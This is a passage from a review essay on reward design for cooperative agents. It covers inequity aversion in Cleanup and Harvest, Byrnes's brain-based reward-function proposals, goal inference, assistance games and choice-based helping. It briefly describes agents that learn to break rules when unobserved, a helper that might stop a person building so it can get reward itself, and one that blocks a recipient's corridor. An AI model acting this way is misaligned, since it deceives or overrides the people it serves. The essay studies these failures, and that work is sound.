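where R is a return and α is now the weight on the agent's own. At ρ = 1 this is the weighted sum. As ρ falls, equal outcomes score better than unequal ones with the same total. (The paper gives 0 as the value at which agents ignore inequality, but by its own formula the value is 1.)

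For Cleanup they chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If both agents get 5, the weighted sum is 5. If the agent gets nothing and the other gets 10, the sum is 7, so the agent should volunteer to be the only cleaner. With ρ = 0.2, the equal outcome still scores 5, but the unequal one scores (0.7 × 10^0.2)⁵, or about 1.7. The formula also uses the rewards that follow an action, so an agent that cleans now gets credit for apples that grow later. Hughes and colleagues' traces instead add up the rewards that came before the action.

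They tested pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. With the new objective, both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten, and the group's reward rose to 0.31 points per step. Equality was 0.77 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.60 for inequity-averse pairs. In the normal version, both agents cleaned in six runs out of ten, compared with three for inequity-averse pairs. So the combination makes the division of labour less lopsided, at least for two agents.

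Its other results are weaker. In Harvest, pairs with the new objective earned 0.72 points per step, against 0.49 for selfish pairs and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones, but each figure comes from a single training run. With five agents in Harvest, changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no significant difference, and even at −10 the group still depleted its apples. The comparison may also favour the new objective, because Wei and colleagues searched for good values of α and ρ but describe no similar search for the inequity-averse agents' envy and guilt weights. Finally, α = 0.3 gives the partner's return more than twice the weight of the agent's own, which is much more generous than the prosocial range that psychologists use for people.

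In all these designs, the researcher picks the weights by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, try to measure one instead. They use an existing data set in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for themselves and a partner. In other rounds, the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, the participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimate how much more a bad result for the partner lowered a participant's happiness when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. They use this difference, 1.118 points, as the weight of guilt.

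They then trained two agents to take turns choosing between safe payments and lotteries. An agent that chose a lottery received a penalty equal to a weight w times the amount by which its partner's payoff fell short of the lottery's average. With w at 0, 0.5 and 1, the agents chose the safe payment 10%, 15% and 40% of the time. With w at 1.118, they chose it 46% of the time, close to the human participants' 48%. Mehta and Shah conclude that a weight derived from human data brings agents closer to human choices than one picked by a designer.

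The evidence doesn't support the claim that rewards modelled on human social emotions work better. Mehta and Shah call their rewards "neurally grounded" in the title, and their data set includes brain scans, but they calculated the weight from only the choices and happiness ratings. The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with a large negative weight as well as a large positive one. They acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant and treat it as a starting assumption. The units also don't match, because the estimate is in happiness points per bad outcome but the agents' penalty applies it to each point of lost payoff. If the participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of about 0.11, and the other results suggest that the agents would then have gambled nearly as often as selfish ones.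 Each condition also had only one training run, and the agents chose the safe option more often with every increase in the weight, so a weight of 1.2 picked at random might have matched people just as well.

Mohamed and colleagues deal with a different weakness, which is that an inequity-averse agent needs to see what everyone else earns. As with the weighted sum, their agents estimate others' rewards from their own. For the inequity penalties they found that this was not enough, because a trace records only what an agent has already received. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned, although the cleaner will soon have apples to eat. They therefore add a forecast to each trace:

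x = e + w · γ · V

V is the return the observing agent would expect if it stood where the other agent now stands, γ is the discount factor, and w puts the forecast on the same scale as the trace.

In Cleanup with five agents, the inequity-averse group had the most even results of any in this line of work. Every agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. The group collected about 12% fewer apples than the best group trained on a weighted sum, but in that group the poorest member got nothing. Mohamed and colleagues also score groups by *Nash welfare*, a kind of average that falls towards zero if any member gets nothing. It was 270 for the inequity-averse group and 70 for the weighted-sum group. These figures are averages over eight training runs that were not used to choose the settings.

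The agents even did better than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards, and the poorest of them earned more than twice as much. But the agents that saw the true rewards also had no forecast, so we can't tell from this comparison whether hiding the true rewards helped. Mohamed and colleagues think that true rewards made the gap between eaters and cleaners look too sharp. With a strong guilt penalty, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether.

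The forecast fails when agents see only part of the map. With a 15 × 15 window, the size Hughes and colleagues used, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. Their estimates of each other's rewards were as accurate as before, but the forecasts were now based on a view of a different part of the map, so agents reacted to gaps that did not exist. Removing the forecast partly restored cooperation. So inequity aversion can work without access to others' rewards, provided agents see the whole map and the same events reward everyone.

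### Human instincts as an existence proof

Inequity aversion copies a pattern in people's choices, but Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for ideas about AI safety, wants to copy what produces such patterns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that future AI systems may rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and that a powerful system with the wrong reward function would be indifferent to whether people live or die. Nobody yet knows the right reward function, but he thinks the human brain gives us reason to believe one exists. On his account, the brain is itself a reinforcement learner, and the reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good also leads people to compassion and to following norms, "at least, sometimes". So at least one reward function can produce an intelligent agent that isn't ruthless, and researchers could try to find out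 how it works.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes uses the word "behaviorist" for rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. His main worry about these ordinary reward functions is that they respond only to lies somebody notices, so punishing an agent for lying produces the same rewards as punishing it for getting caught lying. He expects a capable agent trained on them to learn that breaking rules is fine as long as nobody finds out.

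Byrnes argues that human social instincts also respond to thoughts. Most people would refuse to secretly destroy a planet of happy aliens in return for a cup of tea, even if the planet were too far away to ever affect them. He thinks they would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself, even if nobody ever finds out.

For this to work, the reward has to extend from things a person can perceive to things she only believes. In Byrnes's example, the genome can make the brain react to the sight of a large spider, but not to the knowledge that there's one behind the sofa. If the negative reward came only from the sight, a person would learn to avoid it by closing her eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain contains a learned detector which feeds into the reward. It learns from direct encounters, stops learning when there is nothing to perceive, and continues to respond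 to related thoughts. For compassion, the detector learns about people while they are present and doesn't unlearn this when they are absent.

Designing such a mechanism is part of designing a reward function, which Byrnes distinguishes from designing a motivation. A motivation is what the agent ends up wanting, and a designer can describe it in ordinary language, such as "the humans should stay in control". A reward function is executable code that sends a number to a learning algorithm. That number influences what the agent comes to want but doesn't fully determine it. Addictive drugs are rewarding, yet many people avoid them because they don't want to become addicts. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function to suit what they want. Similarly, giving a helper an altruistic objective doesn't guarantee that it will have an altruistic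 motive. When a reader recommended some proposals for safe AI goals, Byrnes replied that anyone who could write the desired motivation as exact code might as well put it straight into the agent's planner instead of using a reward.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes traces much of human social behaviour to a single brain circuit, which he first described in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). In *Social drives 1* (2025), he divides its output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy and whether the other is thinking about her.

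| | The other is not thinking about me | The other is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward | Approval reward |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward | Provocation reward |

*Sympathy reward* makes a person feel good when a friend or someone they admire seems happy, and bad when that other person seems to suffer. It is the closest of the four to an altruism weight, except that it responds to how the other person seems to feel. *Approval reward* makes a person feel good when such people like or admire them. Merely imagining this approval also produces the reward, which Byrnes takes to be the source of pride. He suggests some people may turn their attention to how they look to others 10,000 times a day.

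Approval reward matters to Byrnes's argument because an agent can receive it while still acting. Someone who feels proud of being honest has a reason to be honest now, whatever follows. An agent that cares only about results will lie if lying produces better ones. But Byrnes concedes that approval reward also creates ordinary goals, such as impressing a friend tomorrow, and that these lead to planning and deception as other goals do.

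Sympathy reward and approval reward can conflict. Sympathy alone would favour slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes, because it depends on her mood and not her consent. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually stops people from doing this. A helper trained on an estimate of the recipient's happiness would have sympathy reward without approval reward.

### Does the existence proof hold?

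One difficulty is that the same instincts also produce cruelty, vanity and neglect, as Byrnes acknowledges. *Social drives 1* lists ways sympathy can fail. A person may not be paying attention to the sufferer, may not see him as a person, may regard him as an enemy or as unimportant, or may wrongly believe that he is fine. Because sympathy with a suffering person is unpleasant, it also gives people a reason to bring about these failures, most simply by looking away. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps looking, and suggests that part of the reason is the wish to be seen as compassionate. *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, a review by Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, supports the point about enemies, reporting that hostile emotions can lead people to see other groups as less than human.

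These failures make human instincts a poor blueprint, though they don't refute the existence claim, which requires only that some people are not ruthless. Approval reward drives status-seeking as well as honesty, and which it favours depends on what the people around the agent admire. Byrnes himself warns that an AI with a human-like drive might feel compassion for other AIs and none for people. He also says that people in whom a drive is very strong or very weak tend to fare badly, and that he wouldn't know how to set the strengths without data. Nearly everyone whose kindness we can observe has lived among people able to resist or punish them, so their behaviour is limited evidence of how an agent that nobody could stop would act.

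Another objection is that kindness may not need a special reward. Beren Millidge has argued that empathy arises by itself, because a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will apply those predictions to similar situations, including ones in which someone else is hurt. Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as feta and tofu. He adds that a learner would soon stop reacting to another's pain if it never brought a negative reward. Mohamed and colleagues' reward model lets an agent recognise that another has gained something, but the agent has a reason to act on this only because the designers added a social term.

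USC Dornsife reports that when psychologists linked someone else's happiness to a participant's own reward, the participant came to care more about that person, and continued to do so after the rewards stopped. On Byrnes's view, a desire disappears once it no longer predicts reward, so this concern should have faded. He could reply that the pairing made the other person feel like a friend and that sympathy reward then sustained the concern, so the experiment doesn't settle whether he is right.

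Readers have also questioned whether the brain does reinforcement learning in the relevant sense. Byrnes replies that it does if the term broadly means that an animal repeats what has worked out well, but not if it covers only the algorithms that AI researchers use today. The broader the definition, though, the less we can infer about today's algorithms from the human case. An existence proof from brains would apply to an AI system only if the rest of that system, including how it learns and what it can represent, were similar enough to the brain.

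The account of the four rewards is also hard to test. One reader listed feelings that don't seem to fit it, such as compassion for a wounded enemy and guilt over something nobody will ever discover. Byrnes answered that people can switch between seeing someone as an enemy and as a friend within a second or two, and that someone who is sure they will never be found out can still be slightly afraid of it. The reader replied that he couldn't tell whether these answers came from one consistent model or were just plausible suggestions, and proposed several experiments. Byrnes doubted that any of them would settle much, because he could explain either result. He described much of his reply as low-confidence brainstorming. As far as he knows, nobody has yet found the brain cells that would sort people into friends and enemies.

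Another reader asked how approval reward could start the punishment of norm-breakers, since punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign of valuing honesty. Byrnes accepted the challenge and proposed two stages. People first turn against those who make their own lives worse. Once this pattern is familiar, people can show that they value honesty by getting angry at a liar. Hughes and colleagues' envious agents show something like the first stage in Harvest, since they get no reward for approval but still fine agents who get ahead of them.

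### What the games can test

The games support one part of Byrnes's case fairly directly. He says the key feature of pride and sympathy is that they reward or punish at the moment of acting or thinking, and Hughes and colleagues found that their penalties stopped working when delayed. The strength of a social drive also matters. In the games, a moderate guilt penalty got agents to clean, but a strong one made some stop eating.

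However, the emotions in the games differ from the ones Byrnes describes. For Hughes and colleagues, guilt is a penalty for having more than others. For Mehta and Shah, it is a penalty for gambling with a partner's payoff and losing, while for Byrnes it has to do with what other people would think. He no longer regards envy as a social instinct. He thinks a child who envies a friend's juice is frustrated because she wants juice, and would feel the same if the shop had run out. If he is right, the envy penalty that worked well in Harvest doesn't copy a human social drive.

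The penalties are also behaviorist in his sense, since they depend on apples, fines and payoffs. Mohamed and colleagues come closest to an exception, because part of their agent's reward comes from a model it has learned, but that model still responds only to events in the game. None of these agents can get a reward from a thought, so the experiments don't test whether such rewards would prevent secret misbehaviour.

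A reader suggested using multi-agent games to search for good reward functions. Byrnes replied that a search can't help if every reward function in the set would make a powerful agent dangerous. He accepts that experiments could help to set the strength of a drive once researchers have used theory to find the right kind of reward. Gridworld experiments can't show that a reward is the right kind, because an agent that can only move, clean and fine other agents has few ways to be dangerous.

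Small games could still test some of his more modest claims. Hughes and colleagues' agents receive everyone's reward trace on every step, so they can't avoid the guilt penalty by looking away. A game in which agents chose whom to observe, and incurred the penalty only for those they observed, would show whether they learn to help the others or to avoid observing them.

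## How can an agent work out what another wants and help with it?

The weighted sum and the inequity penalties both require the other agent's reward, which a helper can't observe directly when that agent is a person. Mohamed and colleagues' agents avoided this problem by assuming that others value the same things they do, but that fails when the recipient wants something different. Another approach, *goal inference*, uses the recipient's actions to estimate what the recipient wants.

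### Inferring a goal from a few steps

Suppose there are two doors, A and B, that only the helper can open, and the recipient wants to go through one of them. The helper can proceed as follows:

1. List the possible goals and give each a starting probability. Here A and B get 0.5 each.
2. Ask how likely the observed move would be under each goal. Say the recipient steps towards the door it wants with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2.
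3. Multiply each goal's probability by that likelihood, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
4. Choose the action with the best average result under the new probabilities.

If the recipient steps towards A, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B, so A's probability rises to 0.8. After a second step towards A, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, so A's probability rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. If the second step is towards B instead, both probabilities return to 0.5.

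Now suppose that opening the right door is worth 1, opening the wrong one costs 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If A has probability p, opening door A is worth

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

on average, which is positive only when p is above 2/3. At the start it is −0.5, so the helper should wait. After one step towards A it is 0.4, so the helper should open the door.

This compares opening the door only with doing nothing. If there is no penalty for delay, the helper does better to wait for a second step and open door A only if that step is also towards A, which is worth 0.64 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.56. Acting after exactly one step is best if each step of delay reduces the reward by between about 0.22 and 0.4. If the penalty is smaller, the helper should watch for longer, and if it is larger, the helper shouldn't watch at all.

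The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 come from a model of how the recipient behaves. A common choice makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its value for the goal:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β · value of the action for that goal)

At β = 0 the recipient moves at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. If a step towards the door it wants is worth 1 more than a step towards the other, a β of about 1.39 gives the two steps probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

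Nobody can list in advance every goal a person might have in a kitchen or an office, so *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, which also accepts images, to propose goals and give each a probability. The model earns more reward when its proposed goals make the person's actions likely, with a bonus for not settling on a single goal too soon, so training needs no record of what people actually wanted. In one test, a simulated person in a gridworld wants to bring together two blocks of particular colours, and the helper has to work out which blocks and speed up the job. A late guess leaves little to help with, but an early wrong guess can waste a lot of time because the helper works towards the wrong goal and then has to change course.

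Zhang and colleagues define the helper's policy by weighting the action suited to each possible goal by that goal's probability. Taken literally, this differs from choosing the action with the best average result. If each door has a probability of 0.5, the helper would open one at random and score −0.5 on average, when it could have waited.

### From goals to reward functions

People's goals are usually more complex than getting through a door, and they trade some off against others. *Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses the usual procedure by starting with observed behaviour and looking for a reward function that would explain it.

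Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of 0 everywhere explains any behaviour, since every policy is then equally good. Algorithms therefore need a further assumption to choose between reward functions, such as a starting probability for each.

Inferring an agent's goals can also depend on which candidate profiles the method considers. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) infer the rewards of two simulated agents in a search-and-rescue task. Their method assumes that each agent maintains probabilities over a short list of profiles its teammate might fit. The algorithm recovered rewards similar to the true ones when the list included profiles close to the teammates' real ones, but it did not converge when the list included profiles with the opposite goals.

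The door example has the same weakness. If the recipient is heading for a berry bush near door A, and the bush isn't on the helper's list of goals, two steps still raise A's probability to 0.94. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the listed goals, so the helper can become nearly certain of a goal the recipient doesn't have.

### Helping and hindering in a Social MDP

Once a helper has an estimate of the recipient's reward, it can put that estimate into its own objective. Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, call the resulting model a *Social MDP*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the single-agent version of a Markov game.) With two agents, agent i's reward is

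R(i) = r(i) + λ · R̃(j) − c(i)

where r(i) is the reward for i's own physical goal, such as watering a tree, R̃(j) is i's estimate of the other agent's reward, and c(i) is the cost of i's action. The model allows any function of the estimated reward, but the experiments use only the familiar altruism weight, so the agent helps if λ is positive and hinders if it is negative. Knowing what someone wants is therefore just as useful for getting in their way.

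The model also lets agents reason about each other's reasoning, up to a fixed level:

- A **level 0** agent pursues its own physical goal and doesn't reason about the other agent's goals.
- A **level 1** agent estimates the other's physical goal, assuming that the other is at level 0. This is enough to help or hinder.
- A **level 2** agent assumes that the other is at level 1 and may itself be trying to help or hinder. It estimates the other's weight as well as its physical goal, so it can accept help or avoid interference.

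Tejwani and colleagues tested the model on a 10 × 10 grid with a yellow robot, a red robot, a flower, a tree and two watering cans. The yellow robot incurs a small penalty for moving the yellow can and a large one for moving the red can. In one scenario, the yellow robot wants to water the tree and the red robot, with a weight of 2, wants to help. At level 1, the yellow robot follows the red robot around without recognising that it is helping. At level 2, it works out where the red robot is taking the can and meets it there. In another scenario, the red robot has a weight of −1 and repeatedly blocks the yellow can. The level 1 yellow robot keeps trying to move the can, while the level 2 robot gives up and takes the red one.

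A helper with a larger weight will make more effort to help. When an agent is within five cells of its goal, its reward per step rises by 0.25 for each cell it gets closer. Moving reduces an agent's reward by 1 and standing still reduces it by 0.1, so a helper loses an extra 0.9 by making a helpful move. If the move puts the recipient one cell closer and the recipient stays there, a helper with a weight of 2 gains 0.5 per step and makes up this loss in two steps, while one with a weight of 0.5 needs eight.

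The researchers combined seven weights for each robot with matching or differing physical goals, which gave 98 scenarios, and made a video of each at levels 1 and 2. Twelve people then judged how strongly the robots were helping or hindering. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the Social MDP's estimates, 0.81 with those of an earlier model based on inverse planning, and 0.23 with those of a model based on movement cues. For physical goals, the correlations were 0.78, 0.72 and 0.08. (A table in the same paper gives slightly lower figures, including 0.83 instead of 0.89.)

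The Social MDP's advantage over the earlier model is modest, and the test favoured the Social MDP because the robots in the videos were acting on Social MDPs. The experiments also assume that both robots see the whole grid and plan optimally. So the results show that people recognise this kind of helping and hindering, but not that the model could infer a person's goals.

### Assistance games

A helper that learns a person's reward function shouldn't simply adopt it as its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning and learns that they want coffee. The robot should aim to get coffee for the person, not for itself.

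Their solution, now usually called an *assistance game*, is a Markov game in which a person and a helper receive the same reward at every step. The reward depends on a parameter θ (theta), which describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the helper starts with only a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act. Since the helper has no reward of its own, its objective is altruistic by construction, though only towards this person.

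A helper that is uncertain about θ has a reason to ask. Suppose the helper at the two doors can ask the recipient which one it wants, but the interruption reduces the payoff by q. Asking always leads to the right door, so it is worth 1 − q. At the start, when the alternative is to do nothing, the helper should ask if q is below 1. After one step towards A, opening the door without asking is worth 0.4, so asking is better only if q is below 0.6. After two steps, the limit is about 0.18. A helper that is certain of the goal, rightly or wrongly, expects to gain nothing by asking, however small q is. Uncertainty also gives the helper a reason to wait, since watching another step provides information about the goal without interrupting the recipient.

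The person, in turn, has a reason to teach the robot. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, in any combination, while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to act as if they were alone would conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It would act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

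When both sides take this into account, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, making only staples over the two rounds is worth 92(1 − θ), which equals the 51 from making a mixture. Teaching and learning both follow from the shared reward, so neither needs a separate reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid, where a simulated person steered a robot for the first half of the game and the robot then acted alone. Expert demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. Instructive demonstrations also visited other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions in each condition, the robot estimated the reward more accurately after instructive demonstrations, and the person lost less reward.

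These solutions assume that the person and the robot can agree on a strategy in advance, which the researchers admit is infeasible with real people. They are also hard to compute, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally.

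### A helper for Minecraft builders

Until recently, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a simplified version of the building game Minecraft, a person wants to build a particular house on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and the helper can't see the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

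The researchers first trained a helper with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then tried a design in which a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to plan. They tested both helpers with a simulated builder on houses that neither had seen in training.

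| Helper | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Prediction and planning | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The PPO helper had learned to do almost nothing because, early in training, it didn't know what the person was building, so most of the blocks it placed or broke were wrong and lost points. It still did nothing when the builder's actions had made the plan clearer, unlike the sensible waiting in the door example. When it was rewarded only for its own blocks and given an extra training signal for correct placement, its share rose to 7.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the helper might learn to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

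They then tested the planning helper with 16 real people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the planning helper, with a helper trained to imitate human assistants, and with an expert human. Participants rated the planning helper's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with the planning helper than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

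This is the strongest evidence here that an agent can infer what real people want and help with it, though the task is narrow. The goal is always a house and doesn't change while the agent is helping. Training also requires a large set of example goals that the simulation can score every block against, and nobody has such a set for most of what people want.

### When the guess is wrong

A helper can observe and apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a stack of two to build a four-block shape. If the person wants shape X, the next block has to go at the side, but if they want shape Y, it can go at the side or on top, because Y needs one block in each place.

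Suppose the person wants X and places a block at the side. The robot expects this move with probability 1 under X and 1/2 under Y. If b is the probability it gave X beforehand, the new probability is

2b / (1 + b)

which is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3. A robot that starts with b = 0.25 ends up at 0.4, decides that Y is still more likely, and completes Y by placing the last block on top. If the person had placed a block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side and also completed Y. So once the robot is more than two-thirds sure of Y, the person has no move that leads to X. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality.

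Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted Y would place a block on top, since that rules out X, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean X, whatever it believed before. They prove that in games where each goal has its own distinguishing action, this reasoning identifies the goal in a single step. But it depends on people choosing their moves with the robot in mind. Someone who wants Y and casually places a block at the side will get the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac reply that their robot still gives people more control, because they can now get each shape. This is true, but a person has to know which move to make to get the shape they want.

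Inference also goes wrong when people are less rational than the helper assumes. Suppose the recipient at the two doors steps towards the door it wants with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. A helper that still assumes 0.8 opens door A after one step towards it and expects to gain 0.4. But the recipient wants A with a probability of only 0.6, so the helper loses 0.2 on average and would be better off doing nothing.

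A realistic model of people reduces this problem. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, simulated builders trained only to maximise reward completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Helpers trained with these rational builders did worst when paired with other simulated builders. The best helpers were trained with builders that combined planning with imitation of recorded players and completed about 26% of a house in the same time. The recordings covered only 18 building sessions by five people, so a good model of human behaviour in a narrow task doesn't necessarily need much data.

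Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot can also underestimate how rationally people act. If it assumes they act at random, it learns nothing from watching them. If it assumes they act perfectly, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that predict the same path. In their grid experiment, the robot did best when it assumed something in between.

When a person looks for something in the wrong place because of a false belief, a helper that infers goals only from movement may conclude that the person wants whatever is there. *MindHelper* (2026) describes a household robot that also estimates what people believe. In one example, a man is wrong about where an apple is. The robot says nothing at first, and fetches the apple from the refrigerator only once his mistake keeps him from finding it. Waiting until then prevents a lot of unwanted help, but the person loses time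 that earlier help could have saved.

A robot can also act to make the person's goal easier to infer, as in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026). At the two doors, a robot might move an obstacle so that the paths to A and B separate sooner, making the recipient's next step more informative. The researchers' experiments do not allow either side to wait, although waiting is sometimes the best thing an uncertain helper can do. They suggest combining the method with language, so that a person states a broad goal and the robot works out the details from what the person does. Another option is to reward the helper for keeping the recipient's options open, which does not require guessing the goal at all.

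## Can an agent help without knowing the other's goal?

A helper that infers goals can only pick from the goals on its list, and it can become nearly certain of a wrong one. Instead of using a list, Franzmeyer and colleagues reward the helper for the number of different states the recipient can reach, which they call the recipient's *choice*. Opening a door lets the recipient reach the cells behind it, so a helper with this reward may learn to open the door without knowing anything about the apple.

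### Three measures of choice

The simplest measure, *discrete choice*, counts the states the recipient could be in after n steps:

DCₙ(s) = number of states s′ with P(Sₜ₊ₙ = s′ | Sₜ = s) > 0

The number n is the *horizon*. Suppose only the recipient's position matters, and the recipient can move in four directions or stand still. If it starts on open floor, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps. If it starts in the middle of a long corridor one cell wide, it could be in any of 7, and if it starts at the closed end, any of 4.

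Discrete choice gives a cell that the recipient almost never visits the same weight as one it visits all the time. *Entropic choice* takes the probabilities into account:

ECₙ(s) = −Σ P(s′) log P(s′)

Here P(s′) is the probability that the recipient is in state s′ after n steps. The formula is Shannon's entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. If the recipient is equally likely to end up in any of eight cells, its entropic choice is 3 bits. If it ends up in one of them 93% of the time and in each of the other seven 1% of the time, its entropic choice is about 0.56 bits, although its discrete choice is still 8.

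*Immediate choice* looks one step ahead and assumes that each action leads to a different state. The recipient's next state is then exactly as unpredictable as its next action, so the measure reduces to the entropy of its policy π:

IC(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

In a game for two agents, a state describes both of them, which creates a problem for the first two measures. Suppose the recipient is shut in a single cell while the helper moves at random to one of four cells. The next state then has four equally likely values, or 2 bits of entropy, even though the recipient has no choice at all. A helper could collect this reward by wandering about. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore *condition* the estimate on the helper's own actions A over the same n steps:

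ECₙ(s) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ | A) = H(Sₜ₊ₙ, A) − H(A)

where H stands for entropy. Once we know which way the helper moved, the next state in the example is certain, and the recipient's choice is 0 bits, as it should be. In the grid experiments they simplify further and assume that the helper will stay where it is for the next n steps. A helper on the switch therefore gets credit for a door that stays open.

The helper maximises the discounted sum of the recipient's choice over time, whichever measure of choice it uses, so the designer has to set a discount factor γ as well as the horizon.

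### Why more options might help

The argument for choice starts from *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive and gathering resources. AI safety researchers usually cite it as a danger, since an AI system might pursue these goals at our expense. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead argue that if most goals require the same intermediate steps, a helper can make those steps easier for someone whose final goal it doesn't know. They speculate that being able to reach many future states is among the most general intermediate goals, since an agent that has been destroyed can't reach any, and resources often open up new actions.

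They support this with a theorem by Alexander Turner and others. Suppose going left leads to one room and going right leads to three, with no way back. If we assign values to the four rooms at random, the best room is on the right three times out of four. The theorem generalises this result. When the states that can be reached after one action resemble a part of those that can be reached after another, the action that leads to more states is optimal for most reward functions.

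The theorem covers most reward functions, but a particular recipient's may be an exception. For example, the best room is on the left in one case out of four. Franzmeyer and colleagues accept that choice is not guaranteed to help any particular recipient. The theorem also requires the two sets of states to match in structure, which is rare in real situations.

A helper can give the recipient more choice in two ways. It can add options, for instance by opening a second door while leaving the first one open, which does the recipient no harm, whatever it wants. It can also steer the recipient towards places with more options, but this harms every recipient who wanted to go somewhere else. The argument therefore supports adding options much better than steering, although the formulas reward both.

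### The door and the dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested choice on the grid with the door and the switch. They trained the recipient to get the apple while the helper moved at random, then froze the recipient's policy and trained the helper. They tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps, where 12 steps covers the whole grid, and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. All ten runs of each setting gave the same outcome.

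With longer horizons and the higher discount factor, the helper went to the switch and stayed there, and the recipient got its apple. With short horizons and the lower discount factor, the helper did nothing useful. Opening the door changes where the recipient can be after one step only if the recipient is already next to it, so a short-sighted helper has little reason to walk to the switch.

In the second grid, the door is always open and the apple lies at the end of a dead-end corridor. The recipient can reach the apple on its own if the helper stays out of the way. With a long horizon and a high discount factor, the helper moved to a distant cell and left the path clear. But with a short horizon and a high discount factor, it stayed in the entrance to the corridor, so the recipient never reached the apple. The helper had learned to keep the recipient out of the corridor because it offers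 few options.

A small example shows why this combination of settings goes wrong. Suppose a corridor of two cells leads off an open area, with the apple in the second cell, and the recipient stands just outside. With a horizon of one step, its discrete choice is 5 outside the corridor, 3 in the first cell and 2 at the end. If the helper blocks the first cell, the recipient is stuck outside with a choice of 4. If we assume that the recipient stays with its apple once it gets there, the helper's returns are:

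| | Path clear | Path blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **γ = 0.1** | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| **γ = 0.7** | 10.4 | 13.3 |

At γ = 0.1, the helper gives most weight to the option that blocking would remove now. At γ = 0.7, it gives more weight to the options that the recipient is about to give up by entering the corridor. A long horizon reverses this. Suppose the open area has 20 cells and the horizon covers everything. If the helper stands in the open without cutting anything off, the recipient can reach 21 cells from any position. If the helper blocks the corridor, the recipient can reach only 20.

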